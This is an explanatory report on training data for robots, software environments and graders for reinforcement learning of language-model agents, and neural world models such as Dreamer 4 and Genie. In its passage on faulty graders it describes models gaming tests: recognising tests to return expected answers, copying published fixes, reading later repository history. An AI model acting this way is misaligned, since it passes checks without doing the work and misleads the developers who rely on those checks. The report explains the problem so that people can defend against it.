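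Filming people at work raises privacy problems that recording a robot in a laboratory mostly avoids. A head camera films whatever the wearer looks at. In a home that includes relatives, letters and screens, and in a shop it includes customers, who haven't agreed to be filmed even if the wearer has. Some of EgoScale's video comes from schools and healthcare, where privacy is more sensitive. A camera on a handheld gripper mostly films the object between the fingers, but Xiaomi's recordings also include head-camera video. Another concern is who benefits, since a florist paid a flat hourly wage gets no share of what a company later earns from a robot that learned to arrange flowers from the recordings.

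### What extra hours buy

More recordings make models better at predicting how people move, and the improvement is surprisingly regular. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and then measured its squared error on 2,000 recordings it had not seen. The errors fit

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

almost perfectly. The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours. With $D$ in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling lowers the error by about 0.002.

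Chen and colleagues found nearly the same slope, $L = 0.03205 - 0.00302 \ln D$, for a mixture of human and robot recordings of up to 10,000 hours. Their line reaches zero at about 40,000 hours, so it has to flatten out before then. Generalist fits a power law instead, $L = (D_c/D)^{\alpha}$, where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $D$ counts recorded movements. Each doubling of $D$ then cuts the error by a fixed percentage, so it never reaches zero. The two kinds of curve look alike over a short range, so a good fit at 20,000 hours gives little idea of the error at a million.

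Lower prediction error is only useful if robots get better at tasks, and three studies checked this on real machines.

| Model | Recordings | Hours compared | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | Head cameras | 1,000 to 20,000 | Average completion rose from 30% to 71% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 | Success rate rose from 53% to 75% |
| Dyna-2 | Head cameras | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Average score rose from 20% to 53% |

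Recordings of people have greatly reduced the need for robot data, but they haven't removed it. All three models also learned from some robot data before the tests. EgoScale's model trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task, or 20 for the easiest. Dyna's trained on up to ten hours per task, and Xiaomi's on a varied subset of a robot dataset with over 7,000 hours. With that subset and no gripper recordings, Xiaomi's model succeeded only 26% of the time.

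Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments shows most clearly how far the need for robot data can fall. After training the model on the 20,000 hours of video, they trained it on 50 hours of people and only 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. For each new task, they then gave it one robot demonstration and 100 recordings of people. It scored 88% at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles. Models that skipped either of the earlier training stages failed.

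The gains get smaller as the collections grow. In Xiaomi's tests, the first 2,500 hours of gripper recordings added 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 added 6. Going from 100,000 hours to a million raised Dyna-2's average by only 8 points, from 45% to 53%. Most of that gain came from one of the 14 tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, which rose from 0% to 90%. If the average weights all tasks equally, the other 13 gained less than two points each on average. That gain is too small to justify collecting another 900,000 hours, unless many other tasks also turn out to improve sharply once there is enough data.

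Small amounts of human data can even hurt performance. Chen and colleagues trained one set of models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, and another on the same recordings plus an equal amount of human video. Below about 1,000 hours, adding the human video made the results worse, perhaps because human and robot hands look and move too differently for a model to connect them from so few examples. Above that it helped, and with the full datasets it raised success on tasks with changed backgrounds and clutter from 62.8% to 67.6%. These success rates come from a simulator, RoboTwin, and the threshold may be different on real robots or when models train on one kind of data and then the other, as in EgoScale.

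### More data or bigger models

Xiaomi's team conclude that data volume is the primary bottleneck, because prediction error depended more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. Their robot tests don't really support this, since doubling either one while holding the other inputs fixed improved success rates by similar amounts. With the same 20,000 hours of data, models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. That is about 9 percentage points for each doubling in size, compared with about 7 for each doubling of data between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. The last doubling of model size added 4 points, and the last doubling of data added 6.

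Generalist found that the benefit of more recordings depends on the size of the model. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. Someone who had tried only the small models might have concluded that more recordings were useless. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the size of their model, so their results can't show how model size changes the benefit of more recordings.

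A shortage of computing power also limited at least one of these studies. Xiaomi's team had 100,000 hours available but ran its comparisons on about 20,000 because of its computing budget. Generalist seems to be in the opposite position. Its training system can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so the 10,000 new hours recorded each week would take about four hours. Training usually involves several passes over the data and many experiments, but on these figures people would have trouble recording fast enough to keep the chips busy.

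A section of Generalist's November 2025 announcement is headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company kept collecting, and by April 2026 it had over half a million hours of data and a new model, GEN-1, which needs about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist reports that average success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones was 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1.

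The jump from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining on recordings of people. The jump from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence about the effect of data, because the collection only roughly doubled, from 270,000 hours to somewhat over 500,000. Xiaomi's last doubling added 6 points, while Generalist gained 35. GEN-1 also used more computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, which probably account for much of the difference. Generalist says a later version, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

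Dyna's results suggest that precise movement data may matter less than Goldberg assumed. Dyna-2 learns to predict future video as well as future movements. In one experiment, the company added 50,000 hours of plain video to 50,000 hours of video paired with hand-movement data. The model's error on robot recordings it had never seen fell from 0.34 to 0.12, according to gmagazine's summary of the technical report. Its predictions of human movements didn't improve, so the plain video seems to have helped it transfer what it learned from people to robots. Goldberg objected that nobody can extract exact finger movements from YouTube videos, but this kind of training doesn't need them. However, the plain video was still first-person footage of people using their hands, and Dyna ran and scored the experiment itself.

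### How far the test tasks reach

The tests cover far fewer tasks than the training data. EgoScale's video covers 6,015 tasks, but its scaling results come from five, all done on a table: rolling a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The robot attempted most of these 20 times for each amount of data. The 71% is an average of scores that give partial credit. A robot that grips the bottle and turns the cap three times gets 60% for that task even if the cap never comes off.

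Xiaomi tested its model on four tasks, such as tidying a sofa and putting away shoes, in homes it had never seen. That is a harder test of whether skills carry over than using familiar homes, but the model's robot training data included the same tasks. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 more varied tasks, the same model had the best results of any the team compared but completed only 14% of its attempts.

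Commercial use gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. At customer sites new to both models, Dyna-2's work passed the quality check 87% of the time, compared with 46% for Dyna's previous model, although both passed nearly every time in Dyna's own building. Generalist's robots have folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks in a row without help. Generalist concedes that its robots don't reach 99% on some of the tasks it has tried, and that some jobs would need a higher rate than that.

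## Software environments for language-model agents

Training an agent to work on a computer requires no robot or head-mounted camera, because the computer already provides a screen to observe, a keyboard and mouse to act with, and programs that respond to both. OpenAI tried to train agents this way with reinforcement learning in 2016, but they learned very little. Ten years later, developers train agents on thousands of software environments, and language models write many of them.

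### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* let agents use existing programs through the Gym interface. An agent received the pixels on the screen and sent key presses and mouse movements, so OpenAI could turn a program into an environment without access to its code. The first release had over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small web tasks, and a few hundred of them supplied rewards. The programs ran in real time, without waiting for the agent to act. When Universe launched, Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that the new strategic battleground in AI was environments and computation, not fixed datasets. Karpathy made much the same argument nine years later.

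Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) thought games lacked the realism of material that people had made for their own purposes, so in *World of Bits* their agents completed tasks on web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Standard methods gave adequate results, but the agents still performed far worse than people. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes the same shortage of rewards that Karpathy met in Universe. Booking a flight or answering an email takes many actions, and one mistake can make the whole attempt fail.

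These agents also had no prior training on language. A person who wants to forward an email can look for a button marked "Forward", but an untrained network receives that word as a pattern of pixels. It can learn what the button does only by clicking it at the right moment and later receiving a reward.

Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025) gives the best-known account of what went wrong. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, or what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then turned to environments, but its agents were still far from mastering computer use. Like Karpathy, Yao concludes that the missing part was the priors, which came from training on text without reinforcement learning.

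In 2019 Yao trained an agent to play text adventures. Although it was built on a language model, it needed millions of steps to get better at one game, and the skill didn't carry over to the next. A person in an unfamiliar dungeon might think that the place is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that the locked chest may contain one. Later agents can write out thoughts like these before they act. According to classical reinforcement learning theory, this should make learning harder, because it adds an unlimited number of actions that change nothing in the game. Yao attributes the benefit to the many examples of similar reasoning in the model's training text.

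The history supports Yao fairly well. Environments for computer use existed in 2016, but capable agents appeared only after language models did. Computing power also grew enormously over that period, but much of it went into pretraining. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI codenamed the computer-use part of its ChatGPT agent "World of Bits 2", which suggests it thought the original plan was sound.

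### One coding task, from snapshot to update

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer takes a snapshot of the program's repository (its code and recorded history) from just before the fix and puts it in a container with everything needed to run the program. The agent's instruction is the original bug report.

The model works through tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. It lists the files, searches for the code that handles dates, changes a line, runs the program and gets an error message. The software adds each result to the text the model reads before its next step, so the model can try something else after an error. When the model signals that it is finished, the grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before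 and must still pass, to check that the fix didn't break anything. The attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The container then returns to the snapshot and the model tries again, perhaps 64 times in all. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares them. If the $G$ attempts have scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

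$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. With 64 attempts, this gives the following values.

| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 7.94 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 0.13 | −7.94 |
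| 64 | 0 | none to score |

In the first and last rows every score equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. Programs add a tiny number to the bottom to avoid dividing zero by zero. The lab has paid for 64 attempts, but the comparison doesn't change the model.

In the other rows, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the ones that opened the wrong file. PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. GRPO estimates this from the other attempts, so it doesn't need to train that network, and it keeps PPO's clipping. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), training also ignores a failed attempt if the model has changed too much since making it, because pushing the model away from mistakes it would no longer make can destabilise it.

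### Neither too easy nor too hard

A task that the model can solve, but only rarely, can also be nearly useless for training. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the variance of its score is $p(1-p)$. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) uses this variance to measure how much the task can teach. It is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves one time in 50, a 13-fold difference. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the formula above, shrinks the difference to about 3.6-fold, because a rare success then gets a very large advantage.

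The right tasks change as the model improves. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a mixture in which the model solves some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never, since it may learn to solve the unsolved ones later. They might drop a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts. A task that no model ever solves may be broken, so a person sometimes has to check it by solving it without seeing the answer.

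Automatic filters do the same job with fewer resources. Endless Terminals, a collection of generated command-line tasks, kept only the tasks that a strong model solved at least once in 16 attempts. This removed about half of the tasks that had passed earlier checks. *SPADE* (2026) describes RLVE as a set of 400 hand-built environments that adjust their difficulty to the model. GenEnv also trains the task generator, and rewards it most when the agent solves about half its tasks, a balance that an equally strong opponent provides automatically in Go.

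Difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks to keep for training. The SWE-smith paper, which describes a collection of artificial bugs, found that a bug's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could fix it but not how much the model gained from training on it.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

If one of the 64 attempts fixes the calendar and three others get the tests to pass without fixing it, all four score 1 and get an advantage of 3.87. Training then reinforces three cheating attempts for each real fix, so cheating will probably be more common in the next round.

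A model might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, find the published fix online, or look at later versions in the repository's history. Developers can hide the tests, cut off the internet and delete the later history, but Barber and Denain's interviewees say closing these loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Tests also measure only part of what an employer wants, because some repairs that pass will be much easier to maintain than others.

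Graders can also reject good work. Microsoft's *Echoverse* is a set of 12 training environments for agents that operate applications through a browser. In its copy of a holiday-rental site, a faulty control for the number of guests made some correct bookings impossible to register. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. In its copy of a chat application, the grader no longer matched the data. Fixing that raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%. A model trained in environments with faults like these learns to avoid correct actions.

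The most reliable graders check what the agent changed, not what it reports. Echoverse compares the application's database before and after the attempt, so an agent that says it has closed a support ticket fails unless the ticket's record has changed. No database record shows the quality of work such as a research summary, so developers usually ask a language model to score it against a list of criteria. This kind of grader is easier to fool. According to Jiaxin Zhang, one grader read an agent's work without running the code, and its scores reflected the style of the agent's reasoning rather than whether the repair was correct.

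### Formal mathematics, where grading is free

In a proof language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a free program checks this. The program accepts any valid proof, however strange, and rejects any proof with a gap. After each step, it shows what is left to prove.

Formal training problems were scarce because mathematicians have written a vast number of problems in ordinary language but far fewer in Lean. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems, often in several versions, which produced around 80 million formal ones. Translation errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still train on a mistranslated problem and could try to disprove a statement as well as prove it. AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searched for chess moves, with the checker testing each step.

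At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they reached a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each and trained on them before it found a proof.

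By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems, and several of the proofs were in a form a computer can check. People still have to make sure the formal statement matches what they meant, because the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the statement.

Even a perfect grader doesn't guarantee that skills learned in training will carry over to other tasks. Maths problems with checkable answers are easy to produce and barely need an environment, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that skills learned from them carry over less well than skills learned from other tasks.

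### Five ways to make an environment

The oldest way to make environments is to pay programmers to build them and specialists to write the tasks. Start-ups and data companies do this, and AI labs increasingly do some of it themselves. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts than to find them, for example when making sure that contractors weren't using a language model to do the work.

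Programmers' records are a second source of coding tasks. Many public projects keep each bug report with the change that fixed it and the tests that confirmed the fix. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how DeepSeek searched millions of these reports and fixes on GitHub. A model installed the software for each one, and DeepSeek accepted a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else. The company trained on 24,667 coding tasks. SWE-smith instead starts with working code and changes it until a test fails, which can produce hundreds of bugs from one repository. By September 2026, DeepSeek was also building coding environments from the work sessions of employees and outside partners, preferring complex tasks and those the model had done badly, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

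Live websites are harder to reuse because their pages change and they may block automated visitors. An agent practising on a real bank account would also move real money. Developers therefore build copies of websites. Echoverse's rental site has 23 database tables and uses real listings from a public dataset, and its forum draws on 2.55 million real comments. Many Echoverse tasks take 5 to 20 actions, and an early choice can limit what the agent can do later.

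In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose replication training, in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves exactly like it. They suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as ones that implement obscure encryption methods, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. The grader can run both programs on the same inputs and check that the results match. Long tasks of this kind also give a model practice in following instructions exactly and recovering from its own mistakes.

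The internet contains a huge amount of software that models could be trained to replicate, but good tests are harder to supply. Two programs can agree on a thousand inputs and differ on the next, so someone has to choose inputs that reach the unusual cases. The model must also have no access to the original program, or the easiest solution is to run it. For well-known programs, the model may have seen the source code in pretraining. Barnett and colleagues, whose company makes RL environments, acknowledge that good tests take substantial engineering and that people rarely need an exact copy of a program. They also doubt that replicating software would teach management or planning outside software.

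The fifth method is to have a model build everything. An agent made general tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 by starting from a category such as travel planning, collecting data from the web into a database, and writing tools for using it. The agent then wrote an easy task, a solution and a program to check answers, and kept making the task harder. The solution could access the data only through the tools, as would the model in training.

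In one resulting task, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The limits on the second day's meals and tickets depend on the hotel's price. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check it. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

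### What carries over to unseen tasks

DeepSeek's own test is good evidence that such environments are useful. The company took a version of the model trained only by imitation and applied RL using the generated tasks alone. The model's scores rose substantially on three outside tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not in the training set. A version given RL only on coding and search did not improve on these benchmarks, although those tasks used real tools and were far more numerous. So the earlier environments had been a bottleneck for this kind of work, and adding more of them would probably not have helped.

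The largest study of how to choose training tasks for these agents comes from Apple. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 imitation apps, such as shops and music players, with a total of 10,472 functions and 458,752 tasks. They then trained 849 models on different selections. With up to 512 tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, spreading the tasks over all 64 apps was clearly better. With large numbers of tasks, repeating an instruction with different data in the app also helped, as did adding irrelevant data.

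The next table shows success rates on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark with apps that other researchers built. The columns give model size in billions of parameters.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| 32,768 tasks from 32 apps | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
| 32,768 tasks from 64 apps, with more varied data | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
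| All 458,752 tasks, four passes | 66.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Szot and colleagues stress variety, and their formula predicts results far better when it includes variety. But in this table, variety at a fixed number of tasks helped the smallest model most and the largest hardly at all. Using 14 times as many tasks, and going through them four times, helped much more. The models learned by copying successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, so the study doesn't show whether RL in these apps would follow the same pattern.

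Echoverse provides stronger evidence for the value of varied environments. Microsoft trained a 9-billion-parameter model mostly by imitating GPT-5.4. When the number of recorded attempts in the same environments increased from 6,400 to 20,000, the model's score on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, rose from 54.8% to 55.6%, but its score on a second live test fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. As the number of environments increased from two to twelve, the average score in the copied applications kept rising, and the WebVoyager score was highest with all twelve.

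The trained model still improved much more in Microsoft's own test environments than on the open web. Its average score across those environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. On WebVoyager, in runs that avoided most blocking by websites, it improved from 66.5% to 71.5%. Microsoft attributes the difference to coverage, since its applications mostly involve logging in and changing records, while the live tests mostly involve reading public pages. Adding Microsoft's copy of a code-hosting site to the training raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%.

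Training a model on a poor copy of a website can leave it worse than no training at all. Microsoft made two copies of each of two sites, a shallow one with short, separate tasks and a deep one in which each step affected later ones. On the live recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model scored 80%, the model trained on the shallow copy 75% and the one trained on the deep copy 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. The Hugging Face test has only 37 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks, but the model also got stuck less often. *CompoWorld* (2026) reports a similar effect from combining environments. With 1,000 recorded attempts in each case, training on combined environments raised the score on a workflow benchmark to 33.3%, compared with 12.8% for separate ones. On two other benchmarks, training on separate environments left the model slightly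 worse than before.

Environments can be built or chosen to target an agent's weaknesses. Microsoft's agent often failed at date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites, so the team built an environment containing only date pickers in many styles. The agent's success rate on styles it had never practised rose from 34% to 54%. *EnvHarness* (2026) found that environments chosen to target weak points produced more useful written advice for a coding agent than the same number of ordinary or generated ones.

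*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) tested whether models do well in new environments only because they recognise facts from old ones. It trained search agents in one fictional world and then moved them to others that shared no facts with it. At every level of difficulty, the agents answered questions as well in the new worlds as in the original, so they had learned how to search.

Adding more training environments eventually brings smaller gains. Jiaxin Zhang describes a project, Agent-World, in which average scores roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. Zhang also warns that few teams properly check whether their generated tasks resemble the benchmarks they report, so skills could seem to carry over better than they do.

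### What models can build without people

Models can now do nearly all of the programming for these environments. In Echoverse, people supply a few example scenarios, and the system expands them into a description of the application, writes the code, and tests a list of claims about how the application should behave. Other agents then attempt the tasks in a browser. When an agent fails, the system works out whether the fault lies in the database, the page, the task or the grader, repairs that part, and undoes the repair if it makes things worse. In one set of 37 forum tasks, agents solved none at first and 36 after fixes to the pages and faster loading. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a similar division of labour, in which several agents attempt each coding task and another inspects their work for factual errors and ways to cheat.

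People still choose which environments to build. Szot and colleagues picked eight categories of app by hand, and Microsoft decided which products to copy. The environments are also narrow. Each of Szot and colleagues' tasks involves only one app, no user asks a question or changes their mind, and the apps contain nothing like a long email thread between colleagues. Jiaxin Zhang says generated environments also mostly lack real login systems, usage limits and software that changes over time. All the successful examples use tasks that a program can check, usually by looking in a database or running tests.

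DeepSeek found that a model can write tasks that are hard for itself. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, the model that had written them succeeded only 12% of the time on its first try, and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. This is possible because the writer can build a task from a solution it already knows, while the solver has to find one. The method can also produce tasks that are hard for stronger models. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made existing tasks harder by adding steps that depend on each other, and Claude Opus 5's score on one benchmark fell from 86.7% to 28.6%. Smaller models trained on recorded attempts at the harder versions did better than models trained on the originals in all nine comparisons.

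## World models: environments generated by neural networks

Every simulator described so far runs on rules that a programmer or a language model wrote. In a world model, a neural network learns the rules from recordings and predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done. This could help where the rules are hard to write, as they are for wet towels and crowded streets. Google DeepMind (2024) said when it released its Genie 2 world model that a lack of rich and varied environments had traditionally been the bottleneck in training general agents that act in a physical or simulated world. It suggested that models like Genie 2 could generate endless new environments.

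### Predicting the next frame

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and make tools in an endless landscape of blocks. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe its world model, which has two parts. The first compresses each video frame into a shorter list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the picture. The second learns how likely each possible next frame is:

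$$p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_1,\dots,z_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed frame at moment $t$, and $a_t$ is the player's keyboard and mouse input. If the player holds down the mouse button in front of a tree, the next frames should show a block cracking and then breaking. The recording contains the actual next frame, so training corrects the network's prediction at every step, much as it does for a language model.

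The network turns random numbers into a frame in four steps, using a form of flow matching, as the π0 models do for robot movements. Typical video models of this kind need 64 or more steps, which would make practice far too slow.

Each practice run inside the world model starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the cycle repeats without Minecraft running. A small network, trained on the recordings to recognize task completion, predicts the reward. Another estimates how much reward would follow after the run ends. Reinforcement learning then uses these predictions to improve the policy.

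### How small errors grow

In a rollout, the network has to build on its own predictions, so an error in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each step adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $m$. After $T$ steps the total is

$$e_T = \varepsilon\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{m^T - 1}{m - 1}$$

The Minecraft recordings have 20 frames a second, so ten seconds take 200 steps. If old errors keep their size ($m = 1$), the total error is 200 times that of a single step. If they grow by 2% per step, the total is about 2,570 times the single-step error, and if they shrink by 2% per step, it never exceeds 50 times. Real errors are less regular, but the sum shows how a model that looks excellent for one second can be useless after ten.

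Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames so the network learns to cope with slightly wrong input. They also have the network predict the finished frame, whereas π0's network predicts the direction from the random numbers to the answer. That direction contains a lot of fine random detail, and traces of it can build up from frame to frame. The final model scored 57 on a measure of how much generated video differs from real video, while a version that predicted directions scored 124.

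The policy can make the problem worse by drifting into situations that the recordings don't contain, where the world model's predictions are likely to be least reliable.

### Where the action labels come from

A world model has to connect each change on the screen with the action that caused it, but ordinary video doesn't show which keys someone pressed. OpenAI paid people to record about 2,500 hours of Minecraft play, along with their key presses and mouse movements, for its 2022 project VPT. It used these recordings to train a network that guessed the actions in 270,000 hours of YouTube video.

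Most of the video can stay unlabelled. Hafner and colleagues trained their world model on all 2,541 hours of OpenAI's paid recordings but replaced most of the actions with a placeholder. With actions for only 100 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. It also learned how actions work in two regions of the game that it had seen only in unlabelled video. All the footage came from a single game, though, and actions may be much harder to work out from videos of ordinary life.

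Some world models need no action labels. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another uses the code to predict the second frame, so the codes come to represent actions such as moving left. *Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that such codes can mix up actions with other changes in the picture. For example, a code for turning right might also include a car driving past.

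Their own world model, Ropedia W0, uses body positions as labels. It predicts what a person or robot will see while walking around and handling things. Its inputs include the camera's path and a stick figure of the hands, drawn where the hands should appear in the picture. A robot's gripper or fingers are also drawn as a stick figure, so one model can learn from both people and robots. Preparing these labels took a lot of manual work because stick figures calculated from the robots' joint angles often didn't line up with the video, and people had to mark or correct the points.

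### Diamonds from recordings alone

Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. They have to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and make an iron pickaxe before they can mine one. An earlier version of Dreamer also had a world model, but it learned by playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer agent trained this way found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

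Dreamer 4 learned from the 2,541 hours of recordings without interacting with the game. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the real Minecraft, in 1,000 one-hour attempts in new random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%.

That rate is low, but no earlier agent had succeeded from recordings alone. The best VPT policy trained without playing the game learned from about 100 times as much video, but it made sticks in 53% of attempts and rarely got further. A policy built on Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model and trained to imitate the same recordings Dreamer 4 used made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Practice inside the world model improved on imitation most at the hardest stages. The researchers helped the agent by dividing the work into 20 tasks, each with its own reward, and by giving it a fixed sequence of these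 tasks to follow during the tests.

Dreamer 4 got much further with 1% of the video because of better methods and computing power. The team trained its models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. The game and OpenAI's recordings had existed for years, so a shortage of recordings had not held back this kind of agent.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14. In the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the same test produced 5 successes. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so things can change while they are out of view. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes turn into other items.

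### The Genie models

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game, while DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a description. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 could run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a version that responds in real time, at 24 frames a second, and stays largely consistent for a few minutes. It retains what a place looked like for up to a minute. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather, which could give agents practice with unexpected events.

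DeepMind tested whether agents could use these worlds by putting a recent version of SIMA, its agent for 3D games, into several of them and giving it goals to reach. Genie 3 received only the agent's movements, not its goal, so it could not simply generate a scene in which the goal had been met. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini language model to reason about its instructions, and DeepMind has run it in Genie 3 worlds too. But an agent that can navigate a generated world has not necessarily learned anything there that it can use elsewhere. The worlds also allow few actions beyond moving around, so they would be poor practice for cooking. They would be poor practice for driving in traffic too, because Genie 3 has trouble simulating several independent agents together, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge.

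Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). That October, it announced Genie 4, which adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and it opened Genie 4 to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, but long sessions still drift. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, calls two minutes double Genie 3's limit. Genie 3 could already run for a few minutes, so the doubling probably refers to its one-minute memory.

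People could easily read too much into such videos. 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, describes a demonstration in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon broke an instruction into steps while Genie 4 generated video of Apollo, an existing model of humanoid robot, carrying them out in a game of checkers. The video shows what success would look like, but it doesn't show that Apollo's motors and fingers could carry out those steps.

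### Testing robot policies in predicted video

A robotics team that has trained several versions of a policy needs to know which is best, but real trials are slow. With a world model, the team can give each version a starting image, generate a video predicting what its commands would do, and score how far the robot gets in the video.

Liu and colleagues tried this with Ropedia W0, a world model trained on over 10,000 hours of video filmed by people wearing cameras and 3,000 hours of robot video. For five versions of π0.5 in a conventional simulator, the world model's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.984 with the actual scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the correlation was 0.996. The world model ranked the policies correctly in both tests.

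The real-robot correlation of 0.996 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only four points on one task: three versions of a policy and a human expert steering the robot. If the expert was clearly the best, only the order of the other three was in doubt, and random scores would get that right one time in six. The test with five policies is stronger, since random scores would order them correctly only one time in 120, but their true scores came from a simulator. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant bias, so a world model that rated every policy exactly 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1.

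Using a world model to choose between plans is a more practical test. Ropedia W0 predicted the outcomes of several action sequences, a separate model scored the predictions, and the robot carried out the sequence whose prediction scored best. The table shows the average share of the task the robot completed.

| Where | Random choice of plan | Best single policy | Plan chosen by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
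| Simulator | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Real robot | 26% | 45% | 55% |

The gain on the real robot suggests that the predictions contain useful information about physical tasks, although the robot still completed only about half of each task.

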